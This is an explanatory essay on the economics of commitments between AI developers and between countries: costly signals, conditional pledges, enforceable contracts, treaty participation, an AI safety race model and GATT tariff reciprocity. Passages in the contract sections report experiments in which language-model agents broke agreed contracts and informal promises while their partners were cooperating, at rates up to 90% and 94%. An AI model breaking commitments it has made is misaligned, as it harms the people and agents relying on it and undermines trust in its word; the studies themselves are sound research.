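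The evidence that leaders persuade people in this way is mixed. The experiment in *Leadership in Teams* tested two of Hermalin's devices, leading by example and leading by sacrifice, in which the leader gives up part of its own payoff. Leading by example worked, but more because followers returned the leader's generosity than because they learned from the example. A company may be less inclined than a student in a laboratory to return a competitor's generosity, so the result is weaker evidence for leadership among firms.

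The optimistic and pessimistic models differ mainly in what they assume the follower knows. Varian's two contributors know what the good is worth to them, so a pledge can affect the follower only by changing how much work is left to do. Hermalin's followers lack information that would change their behaviour. If rival firms already have much the same information about a hazard and are careless because they benefit from it, they will learn little from an expensive gesture by one of them. The gesture is more likely to sway them if the leader has seen something in its own tests that they have not.

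### Signals that cost something

Rivals can also learn about a firm from its pledge. According to Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, competitors want to know that others are taking precautions, so that they don't have to cut corners to keep up. A firm can ease their worry about falling behind only if they believe what it says.

A firm can make its pledge more credible by sending a costly signal. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes four kinds in *Decoding Intentions* (2023) and gives examples from AI. The classification comes from the political scientist Kai Quek, whose *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) sorts signals by when the sender bears the cost and whether it depends on later events.

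| | Cost falls in any case | Cost depends on whether the sender keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid now** | Sunk costs, such as building large test facilities | Reducible costs, such as investing in more interpretable models, which the sender can recoup over time |
| **Paid later** | Installment costs, such as continuing verification or accounting for the use of AI chips | Tied hands, such as a public commitment to test models, which is costly only to a sender that breaks it |

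Sunk costs make a pledge credible only if an honest firm gains more from being trusted than a dishonest one does. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the honest firm gains less, because being trusted raises its profit from 6 to 10 but raises a dishonest firm's from 6 to 13. Any expense large enough to deter the dishonest firm would therefore deter the honest one too.

In the repeated game, a firm that intends to keep its word gains 4 in every period, which is worth 40 at a discount factor of 0.9. An impatient firm that intends to cheat immediately gains 7 and then nothing. Up-front spending of between 7 and 40 would therefore distinguish the two. If the lone careless firm earns 30 instead of 13, the cheating firm gains 24, so the up-front spending has to exceed 24.

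A firm can tie its hands by accepting a penalty that applies only if it breaks its pledge. This burdens an honest firm less than a sacrifice made up front, because a firm that keeps its pledge never incurs the penalty. But someone has to impose the penalty on a firm that breaks its pledge, and the penalty has to outweigh what the firm would gain by breaking it.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. The temptation to break such a promise could be extremely large. An aggressive state could pretend to be restrained until it had the technology, so even an aggressive state must stand to lose more by breaking the promise than it expects to gain. Sums that look large today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made far richer, which Patell and Guest call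 the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which a government's sincere promise may become worthless if the people in charge, or their aims, change.

Their subject is states, but both problems apply to firms. A developer that expects a lasting lead from its next model has a similar reason to wait and then defect, and companies also change owners and chief executives.

A small cost may not be enough to make a pledge convincing. In Quek's experiments on international threats, all four kinds of signal made the sender more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. The experiments did not test promises between companies.

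A perfectly credible signal can still fail to change anything, because in the one-round prisoner's dilemma B is careless however much it trusts A.

### Promises that depend on each other

If an unconditional pledge of care lets a rival take advantage, a firm can instead make its help depend on what the rival does. In Varian's version for public goods, each party names a rate at which it will subsidise the other's contributions before either contributes. Each firm finds it cheaper to pay part of the other's costs than to buy the same research alone. With the figures above, total spending rises from 10 to 16, the amount that maximises their combined benefit. A bears 10 of this and B bears 6. But B would prefer not to take part, since it did better when A paid for all 10 units.

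A conditional promise to be careful can be simpler. Suppose the two firms can sign identical documents that read: "We are bound to be careful if the other firm has signed this document. Otherwise we are free to do as we like." If only one firm signs, it acts in its own interest and is careless. Without knowing the other's choice, each firm must decide whether to sign, be careful without signing, or be careless without signing.

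| | B signs | B stays out, careful | B stays out, careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A signs** | 10, 10 | 13, 3 | 6, 6 |
| **A stays out, careful** | 3, 13 | 10, 10 | 3, 13 |
| **A stays out, careless** | 6, 6 | 13, 3 | 6, 6 |

If A signs, it earns 10 when B signs and 6 when B stays out and is careless. It never earns 3, so the exposure is gone. The temptation is gone too, because refusing to sign no longer lets a firm be careless while its rival is careful. Whatever B does, signing earns A at least as much as either alternative.

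Trust therefore matters much less. In the stag hunt, A had to believe that B was at least 60% likely to be careful, but here any chance that B will sign makes signing better than staying out and being careless. If signing costs 1, perhaps for lawyers and audits, B must be at least 25% likely to sign, because A gains 4 if B signs too.

This example follows one in *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010), in which each spouse in a divorce can hire a tough lawyer or a flexible one. Tough lawyers are always aggressive. Flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else, even a spouse who has no lawyer and intends to cooperate. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, neither spouse gains by switching.

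The general result covers any game between two players who each have a finite number of options. With a suitable set of conditional commitments, they can reach any average outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself alone. Patient firms can reach the same range of outcomes through repeated play, but conditional commitments work in a single round, so they could hold even in a race too fast for firms to punish each other later.

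Some of these outcomes require a lottery. Suppose it is enough for one of two firms, A and B, to delay its product, and neither wants to. They can agree to exchange sealed envelopes, each containing a 1 or a 2. If the numbers match, A delays, and if they differ, B does. A firm that picks its number at random has an even chance of having to delay, whatever the other firm picks, so they don't need a third party to run the lottery.

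*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the result to players who have private information, as firms often do, and who can make disclosing it conditional too. A firm could then offer to open its safety records only to a rival that had made the same offer. A rival that departed from the arrangement would face the punishment without seeing the records.

Like the folk theorem for repeated games, the result does not predict which outcome the players will choose. Both firms could also stay out, since neither gains by signing alone. Kalai and colleagues think non-binding talk can help, because people who have discussed which contract they want are fairly likely to sign the same one.

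### Price-matching guarantees

A retailer makes a conditional commitment when it advertises a television for $500 and promises to match any competitor's price. Such promises can keep prices high, even though they sound competitive. Kalai and colleagues cite two 1986 analyses, one by Steven Salop and the other by Ehud Kalai and Mark Satterthwaite, as showing that these clauses can make the monopoly price each seller's best choice, whatever the others do.

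Suppose two shops pay $300 for each television and share 100 customers equally. If both charge $500, each shop makes a profit of $10,000. If neither guarantees to match the other's price, a shop that cuts its price to $490 takes all 100 customers and earns $19,000. If the other shop does guarantee a match, its customers stay and pay $490 there, so the shop that cut its price keeps its 50 customers and earns only $9,500.

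The guarantee deters price cuts because the response is automatic and hurts the shop that cut first. Customers have a reason to look for lower prices and report them at the till, so the response doesn't depend on the competitor's managers noticing the cut or staying angry about it. But few customers of a safety-critical product could tell that a rival had shortened its tests, and those who could would get no refund for reporting it.

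Matching a price cut benefits a shop's customers, but matching a rival's carelessness puts more bystanders at risk. Any safety policy that lets a firm lower its standards when a competitor does has this drawback, including the clauses about rivals that some AI developers have adopted. A promise to match only increases in care would avoid this and reduce the risk to the firm that raises its standard first, since it would know that its rival had to follow.

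### What conditional pledges need

For a conditional pledge to work, each firm must be able to observe whatever the pledge depends on. It is easy to check whether a rival has signed a pledge, but harder to check how it behaves. A promise to slow down if rivals slow down also has a timing problem when firms must act simultaneously, because neither can wait to see what the other does. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment depend on the other firm's commitment rather than its action. The commitments must still be visible, because a rival can't respond to the details of a promise it hasn't seen. Economists disagree about whether a hidden commitment can affect a rival's behaviour at all.

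The promises must also lead to one definite outcome when combined. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements. Two firms that each promised to test for a month longer than the other would have the same problem. If each firm instead promises to do whatever the other does, both can keep their promises by being careful or by being careless. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the newspaper printing the advertisements, or a legal body, should check that each one leads to a definite price whatever the competitor has advertised. Firms can do something similar by signing the same text, provided it states what each must do if the other has not signed.

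When more than two firms are involved, a pledge has to specify which of them must sign before it takes effect. If five developers each have an independent 90% chance of signing, all five will sign only 59% of the time, and if the pledge requires all five, any one of them can release the others by refusing. Requiring only four makes the pledge more likely to take effect, but the four signers may then face a fifth firm that is free to neglect safety. The theorem extends to any number of players, but it relies on the others acting together to punish a firm that stays out.

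Finally, the firms need some way to bind themselves. The table of signatures assumes that two signers will both be careful. If either can sign and then skip its tests without penalty, they are back in the original prisoner's dilemma. Kalai and colleagues describe their devices as mathematical constructs that may have no natural counterpart in real life. Legal contracts are the closest familiar example, because each party's duty to perform can depend on whether the other has signed.

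## What does a binding agreement add, and what does it cost?

A court or regulator that can punish a breach changes the firms' payoffs. Suppose A and B sign a contract to be careful, and an enforcer catches a careless firm with probability q and fines it F. Carelessness then costs the firm qF on average. In the original prisoner's dilemma, a firm gains 3 by being careless, whatever its rival does, so the contract deters carelessness if qF is at least 3. A fine of 3 is enough if the enforcer catches every breach, but the fine has to be 12 if it catches one in four.

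Unlike the threat of retaliation, the fine works even if the firms meet only once or both know that this is the last period of the race. Once qF is above 3, a firm doesn't need to trust its rival either, because it earns more by taking care even if the rival cheats. The contract can also protect the careful firm. If the fine of 12 goes to A when B cheats, A receives 3 on average, which raises its profit as the only careful firm from 3 to 6.

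A fine that is too small to deter anyone on its own can still help sustain care among firms that deal with each other repeatedly. If qF is 2, a firm that breaks the agreement gains 1 at first instead of 3, and the lowest discount factor at which care holds falls from 0.43 to 0.2.

But the fine must grow with the profit from carelessness. If a lone careless firm earns 30 instead of 13, the expected fine qF must be at least 20, so an enforcer that catches one breach in four needs a fine of 80, or eight periods of a careful firm's profit. The fine must also be larger if it comes late. When the lone careless firm earns 13 and the case takes three periods, the fine needed rises from 12 to about 16.5 for a firm with a discount factor of 0.9, and to 96 for a firm with a discount factor of 0.5.

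*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared enforceable contracts with repeated play among AI agents. Six language models played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, each with instructions to maximise its own points. In single rounds, the models captured 7% of the possible gain from cooperation. They captured 59% when they met the same partners repeatedly, and 80% when they could instead agree on enforceable payments that depended on what each player did.

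Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which the better-scoring models gradually displaced the others, and both figures rose to about 99% or more. The contracts' advantage therefore came mostly from mixed groups that included weak or erratic players. Enforcement in these games was free and never failed, which is an optimistic assumption for safety agreements.

### What an enforcer needs

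A court can punish only what it can verify, so a commitment to "run these tests and file the results by March" is much easier to enforce than a commitment to "be careful". Somebody also has to check the results and pay for the checking. *Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2006) models a treaty whose members fund an independent body that audits them at random and fines violators.

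Auditors make mistakes. Let q be the chance of an audit, m the chance that an audit misses a breach, and w the chance that it wrongly condemns a careful firm. Applied to the running example, McEvoy and Stranlund's condition is

qF(1 − m − w) ≥ 3

With q at one quarter, m at 30% and w at 10%, the fine has to rise from 12 to 20. Careful firms then pay an average of 0.5 per period in undeserved fines. If m and w add up to 100% or more, no fine deters anyone, because a careful firm is at least as likely to be fined as a careless one.

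A fine also deters a firm only up to the amount the firm can pay. If A has assets of only 8, a fine of 12 deters it no more than a fine of 8, so the enforcer must catch at least three in eight breaches to deter it. Firms can partly solve this problem by depositing the money in advance, but the power shift problem remains for a developer that expects a lasting lead from its next model.

### What the contract leaves out

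Even a well-funded enforcer can apply only the terms that the firms wrote down. Economists call a contract with gaps incomplete. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of incompleteness. The terms may not settle what each party has to do, or unforeseen events may make the terms impossible to meet.

A firm can exploit the first sort of gap by doing what the contract measures and skimping on the rest. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, give examples from pay schemes. Managers at Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before, so they shifted the timing of shipments and paid for services before receiving them. Sears paid its car mechanics a share of the profit on repairs, and the mechanics talked customers into repairs they didn't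 need. A developer could similarly pass every test in a safety agreement while moving staff away from hazards the tests don't cover.

Baker and colleagues also calculate how strong an incentive should be when the measure is poor. In their model, a worker's effort sometimes raises the measured result by more than it raises the firm's real value, and sometimes by less. The ratio of the two effects averages 1 and has a variance of V. The best bonus for the measured result is then 1/(1 + V) times what it would be with a perfect measure. If V is 1, the bonus should be half as large, because a stronger incentive mostly encourages the wrong kind of effort. In a safety agreement, a penalty mild enough to suit a poor test may therefore be too mild to deter carelessness.

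Sajja and colleagues also tested how AI agents handle unforeseen events. Pairs of agents negotiated a catering contract in ordinary language and then carried it out over several weeks, while prices changed and food spoiled. In one highly uncertain setting, only three of nine pairings of models agreed on terms that benefited both sides. The agents rarely included terms for supply shortages unless the experimenters prompted them to.

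Nobody enforced these contracts. In 16% to 90% of episodes, the agents broke them while their partners were cooperating, even when the terms were easy to meet. Prompts that told the agents not to defect, or that described institutional incentives to comply, reduced this to between 2.8% and 13.1%. The agents also earned considerably less.

### Rigid rules and escape clauses

A contract can also hold firms to a rule that no longer makes sense. Suppose a test that A and B have promised to run becomes obsolete and so expensive that a careful firm earns 4 in that period instead of 10. If the fine is high enough, both firms run the test anyway.

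An escape clause could let a firm skip the test for a fee of 4. In an ordinary period, skipping the test gains a firm 3, which is less than the fee, so it runs the test. When the test is obsolete, skipping it gains the firm 9 (13 − 4), which is more than the fee, so it pays. Any fee between 3 and 9 would lead to the same choices.

But a firm would also pay 4 to be careless when a lone careless firm earns 30, which is when its rival and the public most need the rule. The fee therefore lets a firm skip the test both when the test has become useless and when the gain from carelessness has become very large. A better clause would let a firm skip the test only after something an outsider can confirm, such as a panel's finding that the test no longer detects the hazard. Such a finding takes time, and in a fast-moving industry the panel may have to rule often.

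### Who signs?

An enforcer can fine a firm for breaking an agreement, but usually only if the firm signed it. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied the same problem among countries, which no outside body can force into a treaty. He concluded that when many countries share a resource, such treaties can achieve little more than the countries would achieve without them.

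The simple version of the model that McEvoy and Stranlund use shows why. Suppose each of 20 identical countries can cut its pollution at a cost of 10, and each cut is worth 4 to every country, including the one that makes it. A country that cuts alone loses 6, but if all 20 cut, each gains 70.

Only three countries sign. Each gains 2, because the three cuts are worth 4 each to it and its own cut costs 10. If one left, the other two would lose 2 each by continuing, so they would stop too, and the country that left would gain nothing. A fourth signatory would not stay, because each of the four would gain 6 by staying but 12 by leaving while the other three continued.

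Now suppose each cut is worth only 0.6 to each country. It takes 17 signatories to cover the cost of a cut, so 17 sign, but they gain very little.

| | Each cut is worth 4 | Each cut is worth 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Countries that sign** | 3 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| **Gain to each signatory** | 2 | 0.2 |
| **Gain to each outsider** | 12 | 10.2 |
| **Gain to each country if all 20 signed** | 70 | 2 |

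A self-enforcing treaty therefore tends either to have few members or to bring its members little gain from cooperating. The number of countries at which cooperation breaks down varies by problem. Barrett (1998) writes in *A Theory of International Co-operation* that three countries are too many for some problems, while even 200 is a small number for others.

Real treaties fit the pattern fairly well. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, contrasts a treaty on fur seals with one on plant pests. The seal treaty, signed by four countries in 1911, banned hunting at sea and let each party's officials search the others' ships. If the parties could not agree on a remedy for a violation, any one of them could end the treaty, and all would then have gone back to hunting the seals towards extinction. The plant pest treaty had 81 signatories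 but required little more than a national office to issue certificates and regulate plant imports.

The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, looks like an exception, because it had many members and strict duties. FAO argues that countries had little to gain by staying out. A 1988 American study estimated that the United States would gain about $1.4 trillion, at a cost of $21 billion, even if it met the protocol's terms alone. The protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that had not signed. Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, is less convinced that the standard theory can explain treaties with such wide participation.

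The static model may also be too pessimistic about how large a coalition can grow. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) assumes that members cooperate only partially and finds that a small coalition can grow large over time. It still finds a trade-off between narrow, deep agreements that last and broad, shallow ones. Shallowness also makes good compliance records hard to interpret. George Downs and his co-authors argued in 1996, as McEvoy and Stranlund recount, that countries may comply with unenforced treaties mainly because those treaties require little of them.

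An outside enforcer solves only part of the participation problem. Suppose the audits needed to stop cheating cost each signatory 3. In the first column of the table, three signatories would now lose 1 each, so the treaty needs a fourth, and each of the four gains 3. In the second column no treaty forms, because even with full membership each country would gain only 2 before paying for the audits. McEvoy and Stranlund derive the general result that costly enforcement makes treaties rarer, but that those that form tend to have more members.

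A government can make a rule binding on every firm in its territory, whereas a contract binds only the firms that sign it, even if a court will enforce it. Firms that stay out do more damage in a market than outsiders do in Barrett's model. In the model, outsiders only benefit from other countries' emissions cuts, but a careless firm can take the signatories' customers. However, there are only a few frontier developers, so their position is closer to that of the four sealing countries than to that of 200 states sharing an atmosphere. Signatories could also copy the Montreal Protocol and refuse to trade with outsiders, although antitrust law limits how far competitors may do this together.

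### When contracts weaken trust

Contracts don't cover everything, so firms still have to rely on unenforceable promises for the rest. A contract can make those promises harder to keep. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994) showed that a sufficiently effective formal contract can make every informal one unworkable, even one that would have produced the ideal outcome by itself. A firm that breaks an informal promise loses its partner's trust and has to fall back on the formal contract, so it loses less by breaking the promise when that contract is better.

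In the running example, suppose A and B have a discount factor of 0.5 and keep an informal promise of full care, which requires at least 0.43. The government then introduces a legal minimum. If trust breaks down, the firms now earn 8 each instead of 6, because the law keeps both of them moderately careful. If a lone careless firm can still earn 13, the promise of full care now requires a discount factor of at least (13 − 10) / (13 − 8), or 0.6. Theirs is only 0.5, so both firms drop to the legal minimum and earn 8 each instead of 10.

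The law helps if it also sufficiently reduces the temptation to be careless. If the legal minimum limits a lone careless firm's earnings to 11, the threshold falls to one third, and full care is easier to sustain than before. Baker and colleagues likewise found cases in which the two kinds of contract were profitable only in combination. A safety law is most likely to displace informal promises if it deals mainly with the worst carelessness and leaves the gains from milder carelessness untouched.

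Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, observed a related effect among AI agents. Two agents had to cross a board by paying coloured chips, and each held mostly one colour, so on many boards they needed each other's help. An agent could promise to pay for some of its partner's later moves, but nothing forced it to keep the promise. The agents broke 32% of these promises on average, with rates ranging from 1% for the model Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

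In some games the agents could first negotiate a contract listing the squares each would pay for. The software then made the payments automatically, and an agent that could not pay scored zero. These contracts raised the agents' joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. In other games the contract stayed in ordinary language, and a separate AI model judged at each turn whether it covered the move. On boards where neither agent could finish alone, these were the results:

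| Type of agreement | Games in which both agents finished |
|---|---|
| Unenforced promises only | 61% |
| Precise contract, carried out automatically | 79% |
| Ordinary-language contract, interpreted by a judge | 46% |

The agents did worse with the ordinary-language contract than with no contract. It covered about as many squares as the precise one, roughly 2.6 per game, but the agents needed help with four. They had to arrange the rest informally, yet they proposed only 1.4 informal deals per game, compared with 3.0 under the precise contract. When they turned down a deal, they cited the contract as a reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% under the precise contract. They seem to have relied on the contract even though it covered too few squares.

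This is weak evidence about companies because each agent played against a copy of itself, most models played each board only once per type of contract, and none of the agents had a reputation to protect. People may also rely on trust more than AI agents do. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment by Kirshner and co-authors in which AI agents acting as employers chose enforceable contracts where human employers had often preferred to promise a bonus.

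### An AI race with an optional agreement

If a binding rule can be badly designed, it may be better to bind only the firms that agree to it. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) examined this idea in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, using a model of two teams racing to build a dominant AI system. A safe team pays a small cost in every round. An unsafe team avoids that cost and advances 1.5 times as fast, but it may suffer a disaster and lose all its winnings. The first team to finish takes the prize, and teams that tie share it.

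In the main example the prize is 10,000 and the race takes a safe team 100 rounds. Two safe teams can therefore each expect about 50 per round. Suppose unsafe teams have a 50% chance of disaster. Leaving out the small running costs and income, the payoffs per round are:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Team is safe** | 50 | 0 |
| **Team is unsafe** | 75 | 37.5 |

Whether the teams behave safely depends on the chance of disaster. Below one third, both teams earn more if both are unsafe, because the extra speed is worth the risk to them. Between one third and about 78%, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which they would do better if both were safe but unsafe behaviour spreads. Above that, safe behaviour spreads without any help.

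Before racing, the teams can agree to be safe, and the agreement takes effect only if both sign. Han and colleagues compare five strategies.

| Strategy | Signs? | What it does in the race |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe outsider** | No | Is always safe |
| **Unsafe outsider** | No | Is always unsafe |
| **Cheat** | Yes | Is always unsafe, whatever it signed |
| **Passive signatory** | Yes | Is safe if the rival signs, otherwise unsafe; never punishes |
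| **Punishing signatory** | Yes | Does the same, but punishes a signatory that cheats |

Punishment slows a cheat from a speed of 1.5 to 0.5, but it also slows the team that punishes. If the punisher loses 0.3, it continues at 0.7 and still beats the cheat. If it loses 1, it stops altogether and the cheat wins, so punishment of this kind is a poor deterrent. In a second version, an outside institution punishes cheats, and the other team loses no speed.

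The model then follows a population of 100 players, who tend to copy whoever is earning more and occasionally try something new. Unsafe outsiders take over when disaster is unlikely, punishing signatories at intermediate risk, and safe outsiders at high risk. Punishing signatories do well at intermediate risk because the agreement, like the conditional contracts in the previous section, protects them from exploitation. With a 50% chance of disaster, a punishing signatory earns 50 against another signatory and 37.5 against an unsafe outsider, which is also what unsafe outsiders earn against each other.

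Han and colleagues compare the optional agreement with a rule that lets players punish all unsafe behaviour, whether or not anyone promised to be safe. At low risk, when punishing sets the punisher back little and the punished team back a lot, the general rule suppresses fast development that would have made both teams better off. The optional agreement leaves teams alone if they take risks without having promised to be safe. At intermediate risk, when punishing sets the punisher back a lot, the general rule leaves much unsafe behaviour in place, and the optional agreement reduces it. The results are much the same when an institution does the punishing. A weaker institutional penalty, which slows teams that break their promise only to the speed of a safe team, suppresses less fast development at low risk but also improves safety less at intermediate risk.

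The first advantage depends on the model's assumption that a disaster wipes out the unsafe team's winnings but harms nobody else. At a 20% risk, two unsafe teams earn 60 each and two safe teams earn 50 each, so a rule that makes them safe counts as over-regulation. If each disaster also did more than 50 worth of harm to third parties, in the same units, the expected harm would outweigh the gain of 10 per team, and the same rule would be justified. The case for not punishing firms that stay out of the agreement is therefore strongest where a failure hurts only the firm that took the risk, whereas the usual worry about frontier AI is that a failure would hurt others too.

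The model also assumes that teams can see whether a signatory is cheating. Each race in the model has only two teams, each either safe or unsafe throughout, and a safe team wins nothing even if its faster rival suffers a disaster. Strategies spread because players copy successful ones over many races. A few developers that expect one decisive race would have little chance to learn this way.

Han and colleagues note that a vaccine race would need a different model, because a company can't collect the prize until a regulator has seen evidence that the product is safe. An AI developer can usually release its system without providing such evidence. Requiring approval before release would also ease the problem of firms that can't pay fines, since the regulator could withhold the prize instead.

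## Why do countries cut tariffs in exchange for cuts by others?

Governments have kept a system of reciprocal tariff agreements running since 1947, even though no court can force them to keep their promises. The system began with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), signed that year, which the World Trade Organization (WTO) took over in 1995. *A World Trading System for the Twenty-First Century* (Staiger, 2021) reports that average tariffs on industrial goods were below 4% once governments had carried out the last of GATT's eight rounds of negotiations.

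These agreements are puzzling because, in the simplest textbook case, a country gains by cutting its tariffs whatever other countries do. Its consumers pay less, and its workers stop making things that foreigners supply more cheaply. Yet trade negotiators call their own tariff cuts "concessions" and expect something in return. The leading economic explanation is that a large country does lose something when it cuts its tariffs.

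### Foreigners pay part of the tariff

Suppose country A imports 100 bicycles from country B at $105 each, then puts a $20 tariff on each one. A buys so many bicycles that B's sellers drop their price to $100 to limit the fall in sales, so A's buyers pay $120 and import 80. If A were a small customer, B's sellers would keep their price at $105 and A's buyers would pay $125.

A's treasury collects $1,600 from the tariff. A's own buyers contribute $1,200 by paying $15 more for each imported bicycle, and B's sellers contribute the other $400. A also loses $150, because some buyers go without a bicycle and others buy one made at home at a higher cost. Overall, A gains $250, which is the $400 from B's sellers minus the $150. B loses $450, which is the $400 plus $50 of profit on lost sales, so the two countries together are $200 worse off.

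The tariff that raises A's national income most depends on the export-supply elasticity, ε, the percentage by which foreign exports fall when the price that the exporters receive falls by 1%:

best tariff = 1/ε

In the example, a $1 fall in the price from $100 would reduce B's exports by 4 bicycles out of 80, or 5%. So ε is 5, and the best tariff is 1/5 of the world price, or $20. Sellers to a small country would take their goods elsewhere rather than accept any price cut, so ε is infinite and the best tariff is zero.

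Now suppose B imports tractors from A, with the same quantities and prices. The table shows each country's gain or loss compared with free trade, with A's listed first.

| | B has no tariff | B sets its best tariff |
|---|---|---|
| **A has no tariff** | 0, 0 | −450, 250 |
| **A sets its best tariff** | 250, −450 | −200, −200 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which temptation and exposure are both $250. When both countries impose tariffs, each is $200 worse off than under free trade. *The WTO* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2009) compares this outcome, shown in the bottom right cell, to the tariff war that followed the American Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of 1930. GATT was a response to that tariff war.

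### Governments that want some protection

Economists have long objected that real governments do not maximise national income. They protect steelworkers or farmers because they care about them or need their votes. *An Economic Theory of GATT* (Bagwell and Staiger 1997, published 1999) therefore uses a model in which governments can have almost any political aims.

In their model, a tariff raises the price at home, which helps producers and hurts consumers, and lowers the world price, which shifts part of the cost to foreigners. The government can weigh the domestic gains and losses properly because they all fall on its own citizens, but it has no reason to count the foreigners' loss.

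Bagwell and Staiger call tariffs "politically optimal" if governments would choose them when ignoring their influence on world prices. At these tariffs, neither government can do better by its own aims without making the other worse off. Each already has the home price it wants, so a small change in either tariff affects the governments' welfare almost entirely by moving money from one country to the other.

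In this theory, a trade agreement is therefore meant to remove the cost-shifting part of each tariff, which may leave a good deal of protection in place. *The Design of Trade Agreements* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2016) gives formulas for a simple case. A government that values its producers' profits no more than other income would set a tariff of about 9% on its own, while the two countries would jointly do best with no tariff. If the government values profits in the protected industry one and a half times as much as other income, it would set a tariff of 24% on its own, and the best joint tariff would be 20%.

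The result also holds in models where firms have market power and governments use tariffs to attract factories or win profits for their own companies, provided that governments can tax or subsidise exports as well as imports. It can fail when buyers and suppliers of specialised parts bargain over prices one to one, as they do in many supply chains.

### Why an even exchange leaves world prices alone

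GATT negotiators look for a balance of concessions, in which each country's exports grow by about as much as its imports. Economists have turned this custom into a precise definition. Let M be the volume of a country's imports, E the volume of its exports and P the world price of a unit of imports, measured in units of exports. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after a change in tariffs. The change satisfies trade reciprocity if

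E₁ − E₀ = P₀(M₁ − M₀)

so that exports and imports change by equal value at the old world price. If trade is balanced, exports pay for imports both before and after:

E₀ = P₀M₀ and E₁ = P₁M₁

Putting these into the first equation gives

P₁M₁ − P₀M₀ = P₀M₁ − P₀M₀

The term P₀M₀ cancels, which leaves (P₁ − P₀)M₁ = 0. As long as the country still imports something, P₁ must equal P₀, so reciprocal tariff changes leave the world price unchanged. The steps also work in reverse, so when trade is balanced, any tariff changes that leave the world price unchanged are reciprocal.

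For example, suppose a country exports 200 tonnes of wheat in exchange for 100 bicycles, or 2 tonnes per bicycle. If a deal raises its imports to 120 bicycles and its exports to 240 tonnes, it still exchanges 2 tonnes per bicycle. If it had to export 252 tonnes for those 120 bicycles, it would give up 2.1 tonnes per bicycle, and its terms of trade (the price of its exports relative to that of its imports) would have worsened.

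This works even if trade is unbalanced, as long as the deal does not change the size of the imbalance. The one-for-one rate also has a basis in arithmetic. One country's exports are another's imports, so no rule could give every country two units of new exports for each unit of new imports.

Reciprocity removes the reason for keeping the excess tariff. If A cut its $20 bicycle tariff alone, its consumers would benefit, but B's sellers would get back the $5 per bicycle the tariff had taken from them. If B cuts its tractor tariff at the same time, A's sellers get their $5 back too. A recovers as a seller what it loses as a buyer, and both countries benefit from more trade. If countries start from a tariff war, each government gains from reciprocal cuts as long as the cuts are not too large.

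A reciprocal response also deters tariff increases. If A raises its tariff to $20 and B does the same, each country collects $400 from the other's sellers, and the two sums cancel. A then loses $200 instead of gaining $250. As Staiger puts it, A now faces the trade-offs of a small country. If A's government cares enough about its bicycle makers to still want the tariff, it should have it, according to this theory.

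The same rule gives weaker countries some protection in bargaining. Under GATT, a government may withdraw an earlier concession, but its partners may then withdraw equivalent ones. If a powerful country pushes through a deal with unusually good prices for itself, its partner will want to trade less at those prices and can raise its tariff to do so. The powerful country then loses part of what it won. Among efficient deals, only the politically optimal one gives neither side a reason to reopen it.

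Whether this happens in practice is less certain. In their 2009 survey, Bagwell and Staiger note that many diplomats from small and developing countries describe the WTO quite differently, and say they knew of no study that tested the point directly. Very unequal countries are also a problem for the theory. A country with much more market power than its partner may do better in a tariff war than under free trade, and in that case it won't accept a deal that ends in free trade.

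### What non-discrimination adds

A deal between countries A and B can affect a third country, C. GATT's principle of non-discrimination, known as most-favoured-nation treatment, requires a government to charge every member the same tariff on a given product. If A cuts its bicycle tariff for B, it must also cut it for C.

C may gain nothing from a reciprocal deal between A and B, even though its bicycle makers pay a lower tariff in A and C leaves its own tariff alone. If the deal leaves the world price unchanged, C's buyers and sellers face the same prices as before, so C trades the same amount. Its bicycle makers also meet stronger competition from B, where the tariff cut on tractors has released workers and capital that can now make bicycles.

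Non-discrimination alone is not enough, because a lopsided deal between A and B would move the world price, and C would gain or lose. *Reciprocity, non-discrimination and preferential agreements in the multilateral trading system* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2001) shows that reciprocity alone is not enough either. If A charges B and C different tariffs, it pays a different world price to each and would rather buy from whichever country pays the higher tariff. A then has a stake in what happens inside its partners' economies, which a rule about world prices cannot remove. Free-trade areas, whose members abolish tariffs among themselves but keep their own tariffs on others, therefore undermine the system. Customs unions, whose members also share a common external tariff, are compatible with it only if their members have similar political aims.

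Governments learned the value of non-discrimination through experience. In earlier European tariff bargaining, a country could negotiate better access to a market, and its partner could later give a third country an even lower tariff. Governments also raised tariffs just before talks so that they would have cuts to offer. When the United States started its programme of two-country deals in 1934, it promised its partners equal treatment and measured all concessions from a fixed date before the talks. It had signed deals with 29 countries by 1947, and GATT followed the same model.

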